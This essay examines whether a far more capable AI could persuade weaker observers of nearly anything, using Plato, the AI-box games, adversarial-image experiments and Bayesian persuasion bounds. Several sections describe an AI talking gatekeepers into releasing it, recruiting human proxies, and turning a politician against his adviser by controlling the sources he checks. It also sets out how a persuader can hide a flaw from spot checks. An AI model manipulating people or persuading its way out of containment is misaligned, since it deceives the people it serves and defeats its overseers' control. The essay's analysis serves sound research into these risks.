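# Can a sufficiently capable system persuade a weaker observer of nearly anything? Persuasion and the observer's ability to check

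## What exactly is the question?

Persuasion means changing what another party believes or does by sending it messages, such as speech, writing, pictures or arguments. Philosophers have asked since antiquity how much power a skilled persuader has, and economists, complexity theorists and AI researchers have since studied versions of the same question. In the hardest versions, a far more capable party wants a weaker one to believe something that may be false, and the weaker party has only limited ways to check.

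Plato raised an early version of this question in the fourth century BC. In his *Gorgias* (1925, translated by W.R.M. Lamb), the rhetoric teacher Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them to accept treatment when the doctor could not. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed in speech before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would appoint the orator. He says an orator can win a crowd's votes "practically in any matter he may choose to take up" (Perseus digital library).

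Gorgias has said that an orator will be more convincing than a doctor about health. Under questioning from Socrates, he agrees that this is true only before a crowd of people who do not know medicine, and that the orator will not beat the doctor before those who do. Socrates concludes that an orator needs no knowledge of the subject, only some device for seeming to know better than the experts to people who cannot tell the difference.

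The historical Gorgias conceded much the same. In his defence of Helen of Troy, *Encomium on Helen* (as summarised by Kathleen Freeman in 1948), he likens persuasion to abduction by force, and the effect of words on the soul to that of drugs on the body. But he also grants that speech would have less power if everyone remembered the past, knew the present and foresaw the future. It's unclear how much of this he meant, since he ends by calling the piece an amusement for himself. *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos*, a modern study, interprets his surviving speeches as claiming that speech is powerless against people who have knowledge, but that this protects hardly anyone because few people have it.

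Plato's scene includes a doctor who knows more medicine than the orator, but a modern version may not. If the persuader is the most capable party present, it may be both orator and doctor, and nobody in the audience belongs to "those who know". The listeners are left with partial knowledge, which is whatever they can find out for themselves without mastering the subject.

### Terms

A man is trying to sell his old car to a woman who knows little about engines. He is the *persuader*, the party, human or machine, that chooses messages in order to change what another party believes or does. She is the *observer*, the less capable party who receives the messages. She is also a *judge* if somebody uses her verdict, for example if her sister has promised to pay for whichever car she approves.

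Her *checking ability* is whatever she can find out about a claim without taking the seller's word for it. She can't assess a gearbox, but she can drive the car up a hill and ring the garage that serviced it. The garage's records are *trusted evidence*, meaning evidence that the persuader cannot forge, though he may be able to select or withhold it. The seller can't alter the garage's files, but he can bring only the invoices from the good years. *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos* quotes the *Antidosis*, an Athenian speech in which Isocrates says that if he were charged over his deeds, the jurors would have to guess what happened from what he told them. Since the charge concerns his words, he can give them the words themselves as evidence, though he still chooses which ones to read out.

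The buyer's *prior* is her probability for a claim before she hears the persuader, and her *posterior* is her probability afterwards. She might arrive thinking it 60 percent likely that the gearbox is sound and leave thinking it 85 percent likely. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, since the gearbox may well be sound. *False acceptance* is the narrower event in which a judge accepts a false claim, as when the buyer says yes and her sister pays, but the gearbox was already worn out.

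A judge can avoid accepting false claims and still know very little. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921), Socrates describes jurors who hear a robbery case with no eyewitnesses. In the time the court's water-clock allows, the advocates can persuade the jurors but cannot teach them what happened. If the verdict is correct, the jurors are "rightly persuaded" but have judged without knowledge. Counting a judge's correct verdicts therefore doesn't show how well she can check claims.

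### Four things that "nearly anything" can mean

People who disagree about whether an AI system could persuade someone of nearly anything are often defending different claims.

The boldest version of the thesis is that the persuader can make anyone believe any claim. One person who can't be persuaded, or one claim that nobody will believe, is enough to refute it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, treats it as within such an AI's reach to convince you that your longtime adviser is secretly undermining you, but not that 1+1 = 3. Its writer also doubts that an AI would need to be persuasive enough to do the latter. Part of the difference is that anyone can check the sum by putting two pebbles on a table. There is no such test of an adviser's loyalty, and a persuader can give an innocent remark a sinister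 reading.

Gorgias makes a weaker claim, that an orator can persuade most people on most matters. The orator can fail to convince the doctors in the assembly and still win, because the people he does convince outvote them. In any group that decides by majority, a few members who can check what they're told protect the group only if the others know who they are and listen to them.

A still weaker version is that, for any given claim, the persuader can find someone who will believe it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could pick a portfolio of human proxies and back the ones who make progress. The success rate can then be tiny. If one person in a million responded, a system that talked with a billion people would find a thousand. One objection is that societies notice such attempts and push back, and the essay replies with examples of dictators who succeeded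 anyway. Its reasoning is strong when any willing helper will do, but much weaker when the persuader needs a particular person, such as the engineer who controls access to a system. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easy early targets, but it supports this with little more than impressions of their characters.

Finally, the persuader may want a single action rather than a lasting belief. Gorgias's patient only has to take the medicine once, even if he distrusts doctors again the next day. Experiments often measure this with money. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes one in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and they gave more after talking with an AI than after talking with recruited canvassers.

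Definitions in use sometimes mix these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first scheme for grading dangerous capabilities, had four levels of persuasion. "Low" meant content about as effective as a poor article, "medium" matched an ordinary op-ed or a conversation with a typical stranger, and "high" matched a person who changes a whole country. "Critical" meant content so persuasive that almost anyone could be brought to act on a belief contrary to their "natural interest". The critical level therefore covers most people and requires a single action based on a belief, but it does not specify which beliefs or how long they last. OpenAI has since dropped this definition. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Its stated reason was that persuasion did not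 fit its criteria for severe harm, which Zvi quotes and rejects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework again.

The conditions of the exchange matter as much as the choice of claim. More time can help either the observer or the persuader. In the *Theaetetus* a short hearing helps the advocate, because teaching takes longer than persuading, and an observer with a month can make enquiries. But a reader commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* fears that an AI would use three months to give someone warm feelings about a topic and hostile ones towards anyone who disagrees, much as people fall in love against their better judgment. He gives no data, but if he is right, a ten-minute experiment would miss the effect. The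 channel (text, voice, video, presence in the room) limits both what the persuader can send and what it can learn about the observer. An observer who is able to end the conversation can also protect themselves without understanding the argument.

| Claim | More time | A wider channel | Freedom to walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any person, any claim | Allows more attempts, but also lets every observer check and ask others | Cannot rescue the claim if some observers accept only short text | Comes close to refuting it, since some people will leave at once |
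| Most people, most claims | Repetition reaches more people, and so do rebuttals | Voice, images and personal details may raise the share who agree | Everyone who leaves early counts as a failure |
| Some suitable person, a given claim | Lets the persuader try more candidates | The number of people within reach matters more than richness | Hardly matters, unless the persuader needs one particular person |
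| A single action | Minutes may be enough, and delay usually helps the observer | Reaching the observer at the moment of decision matters most | Protects the observer if leaving means not acting |

### A scale of checking

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender, because one would have to judge whether the man's words about health are true and his treatments right. If so, a weaker observer can defend itself against persuasion only by gaining the expertise it lacks.

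A simple case gives a less discouraging picture. A contractor tells a town official who is not an engineer that his new bridge is safe, and she must decide whether to open it.

She may have no way to check what the contractor tells her. Then she has only his word and his reputation to rely on, and she may suspect he would say the same thing about a bad bridge.

She may be able to check that a document is genuine. If the contractor gives her a laboratory's load-test certificates, she can call the laboratory to confirm that it issued them. That would expose a forgery, but he can still choose which certificates to show her. If the laboratory tested eight spans and one failed, he can show her the seven genuine certificates for the spans that passed, and she'll notice the omission only if she knows how many spans there were.

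She may be able to check a few items of her own choice. Suppose the bridge has 400 welds and 20 of them are bad. If she picks ten at random and sends an independent tester to examine them, there is about a 60 percent chance that all ten are good and she misses the problem. With 60 welds, that chance falls below 4 percent. But this works only because many welds are bad. If the bridge's safety depends on one bad weld, a random 60 will miss it 85 percent of the time. A clever persuader who has to hide something will therefore prefer to hide it in one place, where spot checks are likely to miss it.

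Or she may have the whole job done again, with new calculations from the drawings and a test of every weld, so that she doesn't rely on the contractor's word at all. This is the only kind of check that Socrates allowed for, and it takes about as much work as the original job. It also requires people as competent as the contractor, and a weaker observer has no such people when the persuader is more capable than everyone available.

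The two middle levels are the reason to doubt the argument in the *Charmides*, because the official needs no knowledge of engineering to make a telephone call or draw random numbers. Somebody competent still has to test the welds, so she has to trust a tester with no stake in the result instead of the contractor, who has one. The arrangement fails if the contractor can bribe the tester.

### Right on average, or right against a persuader who is looking for errors

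An official who approves every bridge accepts every false claim a contractor makes. If 95 percent of contractors tell the truth, she is still right 95 percent of the time, because her accuracy depends only on how honest the contractors are.

Even a judge who checks claims has two error rates. Her average error is the probability that she gets a case wrong when cases arrive in their usual mix. Her worst-case rate of false acceptance is the probability that she accepts a false claim when both the claim and the message are the ones that suit the persuader best. If A(c, m) is the probability that she accepts claim c after message m, the worst-case rate is the maximum of A(c, m) over all false claims c and all messages m that the persuader could send.

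The weld example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose one official tests 60 welds chosen at random for each bridge, while another always tests the same 60 positions because they are easy to reach. When careless contractors leave 20 bad welds in random places, both officials miss the faults equally rarely, less than 4 percent of the time, so no one could tell the officials apart from the record of past inspections. But a contractor who learns how they work can put his bad welds outside the second official's 60 positions and pass every time. Knowing the first official's method doesn't help him, because she has not yet chosen which welds to test.

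A persuader doesn't have to understand the judge if it can keep trying. Suppose each misleading presentation has a 1 percent chance of fooling the judge, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A persuader with a good enough copy of the judge can make the failed attempts in private and send only the one that works.

So a test in which nobody was trying hard to fool the judge gives little beyond an average. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI accounted for something similar on the persuader's side by planning to test versions of its models tailored to each kind of misuse, to measure the "worst known case". The word "known" is important because a search that finds no error may have been too weak. A proof, unlike a search, can set a ceiling on the probability that the judge accepts a false claim, whatever the persuader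 says. Complexity theorists call this guarantee *soundness*. An official who never opens any bridge has perfect soundness, so theorists pair it with *completeness*, a guarantee that an honest contractor can convince her of a true claim with at least a stated probability.

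## Does greater intelligence imply unlimited persuasive power?

Nobody has proved a limit on how often a human listener will accept false claims from the most capable persuader possible, and no experiment has tested anyone against such a persuader. People who disagree about the limits of persuasion therefore have to extrapolate, either from the persuaders they know or from what they know about listeners.

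### Room above the best human persuaders

The simplest argument for very strong persuasion runs as follows:

1. People differ widely in how well they persuade, and much of the difference is skill.
2. The best human persuaders have probably not reached the limit of that skill.
3. Whatever the skill consists of (reading people, choosing words, remembering what worked), a more intelligent system could have more of it.

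C: A sufficiently intelligent system could persuade better than any human.

A more intelligent system could plausibly be more persuasive than any human, and the donation experiment in which an AI system raised more than recruited canvassers supports this a little. But its persuasive power would be unlimited only if persuasion kept improving as skill rose, and in many tasks extra skill stops helping beyond some point. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. Weather forecasters differ in skill, but even the best can say little about a particular day a month ahead, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they swamp the forecast.

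The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, who believed he could help their haemophiliac son. He probably wouldn't have had the same hold over a couple with a healthy child. If famous persuaders owe much of their success to circumstances like these, people differ less in persuasive skill than their results suggest.

Evolution gives another reason for doubt. Humans have been trying to persuade each other for as long as they've had language, often with food, mates or status at stake. So natural selection may have left less room to surpass the best human persuaders than the best human mathematicians, since mathematics hardly affected anyone's survival. I'd give this argument only limited weight, though, because a machine can study millions of conversations, which no human persuader has ever been able to do.

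### The space of possible messages

A second argument starts from the messages instead of the persuader:

1. The number of possible messages is astronomically large.
2. Nobody designed the human mind to respond sensibly to all of them.
3. So some messages probably have far more extreme effects than any that people have yet come across.
4. A sufficiently intelligent system could find those messages.

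C: A sufficiently intelligent system could produce extreme effects with words alone.

The first premise is easy to grant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, strings of ten words. Most are gibberish, but if only one in a billion makes sense, that leaves 10³¹ meaningful strings.

The third premise has some theoretical support. In machine learning, an *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model err, such as a photograph of an elephant with slight changes to its pixels that a network labels as a clock. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions and it sometimes errs on ordinary noisy inputs, as humans do. But the claim is about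 mislabelling, and getting someone to call a cat a dog is much easier than persuading them to give away their house.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, defends the existence of such messages in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). He writes that if someone can't think of any argument that would convince them of something, this means only that their brain has searched and not yet found one. He's right that a failure of imagination is weak evidence that no such argument exists. But the persuader also has to search, and the fourth premise is only an assumption that its search succeeds.

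### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky also tried the matter out on people. Some of those he argued with proposed keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with one communication channel to its programmers, and said they could always refuse to let it out. So he offered to play the AI himself, in a private text chat, with the sceptic as "gatekeeper". In 2002 Yudkowsky published an account of the first two games and a set of rules, which he wrote after the second game but says he had followed in both:

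- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including illogic and flat refusal, but must keep talking until the agreed time (at least two hours in the first games) is up.
- The gatekeeper alone decides, and may not talk to friends during the game.
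- If the gatekeeper tests anything the AI says, the AI player announces the result. A supposed cure for cancer works if the AI player says it works.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept the AI in. Both let him out. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two.

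Other players have had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, after an earlier loss. He then lost two more games as the AI. One of them lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, and he would have earned $750 instead of $300 if he had won it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's loss to a different player.

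As an argument, the games come to this:

1. Humans playing the AI have sometimes talked a determined gatekeeper into releasing them, using only text.
2. A much more intelligent AI would persuade at least as well as they did.
3. The game is enough like guarding a real AI for its results to carry over.

C: A much more intelligent AI would at least sometimes talk its way out.

The secrecy makes the first premise hard to assess. A gatekeeper may type the words because an argument convinced them, because they're bored, or because they think a surprising result would get people talking about AI risk. These reasons have very different implications for a real guard, and outsiders can't tell from the outcome alone which one applied. They also can't confirm that the players kept to the rules. Yudkowsky says he bribed nobody and used no special trick, and the two expensive losses make it less likely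 that he arranged his wins. Still, like the town official who rings the laboratory, a reader can confirm only that the gatekeeper announced the result.

Yudkowsky says he keeps the transcript secret because people would otherwise read it and say they wouldn't have been persuaded. This is a reasonable concern, since a message well suited to one person may look weak to everyone else. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from studying what worked. Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

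Five games are too few to show that gatekeepers are more likely to hold out when more money is at stake. He won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but if the stakes made no difference, three wins scattered at random over five games would include both low-stakes games 30 percent of the time. The opponents also differed, since the first two had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, whereas he thought the later ones were mostly curious.

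The third premise could fail in either direction. The AI player is only human, so the games may understate what a superintelligent system could do. They may also overstate it, because the gatekeeper can't check anything. The AI player chooses the result of every test, and the gatekeeper can't leave or ask a colleague. Real guards could have all the protections that these rules remove. The stakes are also low in the games, since nobody dies if the gatekeeper gives in.

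### Caplan's ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the idea of unlimited persuasive power in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", because words don't work that way. Wiblin agreed. He had already granted that any intelligence can manipulate people only so much, though he added that nobody knows where the limit lies.

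Caplan's argument assumes that no short message can lead a person with no wish to die to suicide. He doesn't defend this assumption, and I think most people would accept it because they've heard a great many short sentences and none has had a similar effect. But hardly any of those sentences came from someone trying to find the most harmful one, so they are weak evidence about what the most harmful message could do.

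Even if Caplan is right, his example is about the hardest possible for a persuader. It limits the persuader to ten words and one named target, and it involves the act people resist most. Elsewhere in the interview, he is much less confident about people's resistance. He thinks it's very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a biased news source for a long time without absorbing its outlook, even if they know about the bias. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Huemer, about a school that spends all day telling its pupils true stories about bad things that Jews have done. Every story would pass a fact-check, but the pupils would still end up with a badly false picture.

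Caplan also estimates, from polls of his Twitter followers, that his book in favour of having more children has led to hundreds of births, perhaps over a thousand. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had tipped his decision at 10 or 20 percent. He had already more or less agreed with its general idea, and having children had been a close call for him. These are self-reports, and nobody can check what the parents would have done otherwise. But they are consistent with persuasion having little effect on a settled preference and quite a large effect when someone is already close to undecided, or when the persuader has months to work with.

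### Finding the right message

Suppose that a string of ten words with an extreme effect on Caplan does exist. A persuader that tested a billion strings a second would need 10³¹ seconds to test all 10⁴⁰, which is about 20 trillion times the age of the universe. So it can't search blindly and needs either a model of Caplan that predicts his reactions or feedback from Caplan himself, preferably both.

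By a rough calculation, the expected gain from choosing among many messages is proportional to how well the persuader's model predicts their effects. Suppose the messages' true effects and the model's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. If the persuader sends the highest-scoring of N messages, the expected effect is ρ × m(N) standard deviations above that of the average message, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve, about 3.2 for a thousand draws and 4.9 for a million.

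With a poor model of the person (ρ = 0.1), searching a million messages instead of a thousand raises the expected effect from 0.32 to 0.49 standard deviations. With a better model (ρ = 0.5), searching a thousand messages gives 1.6 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, improving the model increases the effect far more than searching for longer. The result would change if a few messages had effects far outside the bell curve, as assumed in the argument from message space, but the persuader would still need a model good enough to recognise them.

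Researchers have run something close to this test on human vision. To fool an image-recognition network, an attacker with access to its internal settings calculates how a small change to each pixel would shift the network's output, adjusts all the pixels to match, and repeats. Nobody has that kind of access to a brain, so *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used ten networks as a stand-in, with an added layer of blurring to imitate the eye. The researchers altered photographs so that the networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage, then showed the altered photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but no longer lines up with it.

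The altered images did influence people's answers. Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, report the size of the effect in an experiment with the same number of participants, the same pairs of categories and the same strength of alteration. It may well be the same data, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the altered images than with the controls (95 percent confidence interval), a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they got 13.5 percent of the altered images wrong, against 8.9 percent of the controls. The researchers accept that some of this may be because the alteration hid useful parts of the picture.

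To avoid that problem, Veerabadran and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with just under 400 people. Participants looked at two almost identical versions of a photograph for as long as they wanted, then chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a 255-step scale. People favoured the same version as the networks, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and by 5 to 7 in the other two.

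These effects are small, and they appeared when neither answer contradicted what the photograph plainly showed, so the alteration worked as a tie-breaker. The networks, by contrast, mostly switch to the wrong category.

There is also evidence that people and networks interpret adversarial images in largely different ways. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people seldom gave an adversarial image the same label as networks did, even when several networks confidently agreed. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. These results are compatible with shifts of a few percentage points when people are forced to choose between nearly equal options, but they count against strong control of what people see.

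A crude model of the observer, with no feedback from the individual, produced a small push in the intended direction. This supports the view that a persuasive message can exist without the persuader being able to find it. It doesn't establish an upper limit on persuasion, because a persuader with a long record of one person's reactions would have a much better model than the researchers had. It is also unclear how far the result extends to beliefs. Pixels are unusually easy to optimise because an attacker can change each one slightly and calculate the effect, whereas a sentence changes by whole words.

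A persuader might use feedback to make up for a poor model of its listener. If the listener's reactions are chaotic, like the weather, any error in the persuader's knowledge grows exponentially, and each tenfold improvement in its measurements extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount. It is unsettled whether human minds behave this way during a conversation. But a persuader who is present doesn't have to forecast the whole conversation. It can say something, watch the reaction and adjust, much as a pinball player keeps the ball up without knowing where it will be in a minute. This is another reason the AI-box rule against leaving matters so much, since a gatekeeper who reads one message and leaves gives the AI almost nothing to adjust to.

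### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the most developed case that listeners are hard to fool. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. The abstract of a talk for the University of New England gives examples ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. Mercier argues that people who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so "evolution makes gullibility maladaptive" (quoted in the New York Journal of Books). Humans therefore have what he calls open vigilance mechanisms, which weigh various cues to reject harmful messages while still letting good evidence change people's minds.

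People do sometimes accept false confessions, spread wild rumours and fall for quack medicine. Mercier's summary, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, attributes these failures to bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. That may be the right description of human psychology, but a persuader looking for errors needs only one bug, even if the rest of the mechanism is sound. In *Book Review*, a notice of Mercier's book on the website Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agrees that people have greatly exaggerated the gullibility of the average person, but doesn't accept that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful.

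Mercier's case also depends on vigilance, which evolved among speakers about as clever as their listeners, continuing to work against a very different kind of persuader. His evidence from propaganda and advertising mostly concerns the same message sent to millions of people, not adapted to each of them, and in election campaigns rivals also respond to it.

A capable AI adviser might pass the checks that vigilant people reasonably use. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an invented case in which an AI turns a politician against his adviser. The politician has good reasons to listen. He once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Six other sources support the accusation, though all of them trace back to the same AI. When he asks for the case against the accusation,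 the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments it can find. He has considered the source's track record, looked for corroboration and asked for the other side, which is roughly what one would advise a careful person to do. The paper offers little evidence that events would go this way, but the story shows how someone could be vigilant and still be wrong if the persuader controls the information he checks against.

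### A slight edge may be enough

Many people who worry about persuasive AI would accept most of the objections above. They reply that a system doesn't need unlimited power over anyone to be dangerous if it can slightly influence many people or choose whom to approach.

Suppose an election has 10,001 voters, each equally likely to vote either way, and a persuader raises each voter's probability of choosing its candidate from 50 to 54 percent. This shift is about as small as the ones in the image experiments, and it changes the vote of only about one person in 25. The candidate can then expect about 5,400 votes, with a standard deviation of about 50, so victory is practically certain.

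The example favors the persuader because it assumes that everyone is undecided, that they vote independently, that the effect lasts until polling day and that nobody is pushing the other way. A rival with the same skill could cancel the advantage completely. If most voters have made up their minds, the same technique persuades far fewer of them, which could reconcile Mercier's failed campaigns with Caplan's successful book.

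Machines have an advantage in numbers. In the podcast, Wiblin relayed Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI systems no more capable than smart humans could still overwhelm them, because people can copy software onto new hardware far faster than they can raise children. Caplan replied that he wouldn't worry as long as humans had programmed the machines to serve human ends. His reply concerns the machines' goals and doesn't address the argument about numbers.

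How much an AI gains from having a choice of targets depends on how many people must agree to release it. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of five gatekeepers, who decide independently. If any one of them can release it, it has a 67 percent chance of getting out. If it needs a majority, the chance is about 6 percent, and if it needs all five, 0.03 percent. Yudkowsky suggested a committee as a variant for future games, but said he didn't have time to run it himself.

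The low figures depend heavily on the gatekeepers being independent of one another. But the gatekeepers would share many weaknesses, and they might hear the same argument or rely on the same AI adviser. If an argument that works on one of them always works on the others, the AI still has a 20 percent chance of succeeding under a rule that requires all five to agree.

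## How far can an observer who reasons correctly but cannot check be moved?

Economists have studied an observer who, unlike the AI-box gatekeepers, has none of the usual human flaws in reasoning. She applies the rules of probability correctly and takes the persuader's goals into account, but she can't check anything the persuader tells her. There are proofs of how far a persuader can move her, and they hold however clever the persuader is.

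### When talk is free

Suppose the contractor can tell the town official whatever he likes about his bridge. Lying has no downside for him, and he wants her to open the bridge whether or not it is safe. If some sentence made her more likely to open the bridge, a contractor with an unsafe bridge would say it as readily as one with a safe bridge. So she learns nothing from the sentence, and she does best to decide as if he had said nothing.

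Economists call messages of this kind *cheap talk*. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that when two parties' interests are perfectly opposed, any response that helps the listener hurts the speaker, so the speaker would avoid the message that prompts it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone. The only equilibria here are "babbling" ones, in which the message carries no information and the listener ignores it, so a more capable contractor does no better.

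Most advisers share some interests with the people they advise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such an adviser can convey. Suppose the right amount to spend on a repair is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 million. An engineer advising an official knows the right amount but always wants her to spend £100,000 more. If she believed his exact figures, he would add £100,000 to each one, so they can't be credible.

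But he can credibly say whether the right figure is above or below £300,000. She then spends the average for the range he names, either £150,000 or £650,000. If the right figure is exactly £300,000, he would like her to spend £400,000, which is equally far from both. He prefers the smaller budget when the right figure is lower and the larger one when it is higher, so he gains nothing by lying. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, he cannot credibly divide the range more finely with a bias this large. An engineer who wanted only £10,000 extra could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, while one who wanted £250,000 extra could convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

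Even a persuader who always wants the same outcome can be informative if they don't care how it comes about. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. His advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the buyer better off. Wolitzky warns that this honesty may be fragile, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

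All these results assume that the observer knows what the persuader wants. If the official thinks the contractor may be someone who would warn her about a bad bridge, his assurance gives her some reason to believe the bridge is good, and a dishonest contractor can exploit that.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A persuader can often do much better by giving up the freedom to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely (the model assumes she convicts at exactly 50 percent). Both initially think the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty.

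The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result. She acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 percent who are guilty if the investigation is conclusive. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

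Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, the probability of guilt is 30/60, so she convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, half of them innocent, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

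She hasn't made a mistake, and she isn't worse off on average. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. Now she correctly acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is still right in 70, and only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

His power comes from the obligation to report honestly. Without it he would announce "guilty" every time, the judge would learn nothing, and she would acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real rules that bind persuaders in a similar way. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. A car salesman can get some of the same effect by admitting to some customers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the others more likely to believe him.

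### Deriving the ceiling

The prosecutor's 60 percent is the most that any persuader could achieve with this judge. To see why, suppose that a persuader sends message *m* with probability *q(m)*, and let *μ(m)* be the observer's posterior after hearing it. By the definition of conditional probability, *q(m)μ(m)* is the probability that the claim is true and the persuader sends *m*. Adding this up over all possible messages gives the total probability that the claim is true, which is the prior *p*:

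Σ *q(m)μ(m)* = *p*

In other words, the observer's posteriors must average out to her prior. If some messages raise her credence, others must lower it.

Now let *Q* be the probability that her posterior reaches some threshold *t*. The messages that get it there contribute at least *tQ* to the sum, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. So *tQ* is at most *p*, which gives the first bound:

*Q* ≤ *p/t*

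The second bound concerns false claims. When the observer's posterior is at least *t*, the claim is false with probability at most 1 − *t*. The probability that the claim is false and her posterior still reaches *t* is therefore at most (1 − *t*)*Q*, which is at most (1 − *t*)*p/t*. Since the claim is false with probability 1 − *p*, dividing by this gives:

P(posterior reaches *t*, given that the claim is false) ≤ *p*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *p*))

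For the prosecutor, *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5. He reaches both the first bound, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, and the second, which is 0.15/0.35, or 3/7.

The ceiling is much lower when the observer finds a claim implausible and won't act on it without strong evidence. With *p* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.9, the persuader can bring her to the threshold at most 1.1 percent of the time. If the claim is false, she reaches it at most 0.11 percent of the time, or about once in 890 attempts.

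Neither formula includes the persuader's intelligence or the number of messages it can choose from. Intelligence can only help a persuader get closer to the ceiling. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) studies this by accounting for the computing resources a persuader needs to produce a persuasive message, which Kamenica and Gentzkow leave out. They also prove that no other communication game, including cheap talk, would give the persuader a larger gain than theirs, so the ceiling holds even if the persuader isn't bound to report honestly.

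More time doesn't help the persuader either, even if it can talk for months and only needs the observer's credence to reach 90 percent once. If the conversation stops the first time this happens, everything the persuader has said is in effect one long message, so the same derivation applies.

### What a persuader can still do under the ceiling

A persuader is much more likely to succeed if any false claim will do. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated claims, each with a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9. At the ceiling, an average of about 11 claims reach the threshold, and about one of those is false. The chance that the observer accepts at least one false claim is about 67 percent.

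The ceiling is also high for actions that make sense at low credence. Suppose a building manager will evacuate if she thinks there is at least a 2 percent chance of a bomb, and her prior is 1 percent. Under the second bound, a persuader can trigger an evacuation in up to 49 percent of cases where there is no bomb. Her low threshold may be right, but it makes her easy to move.

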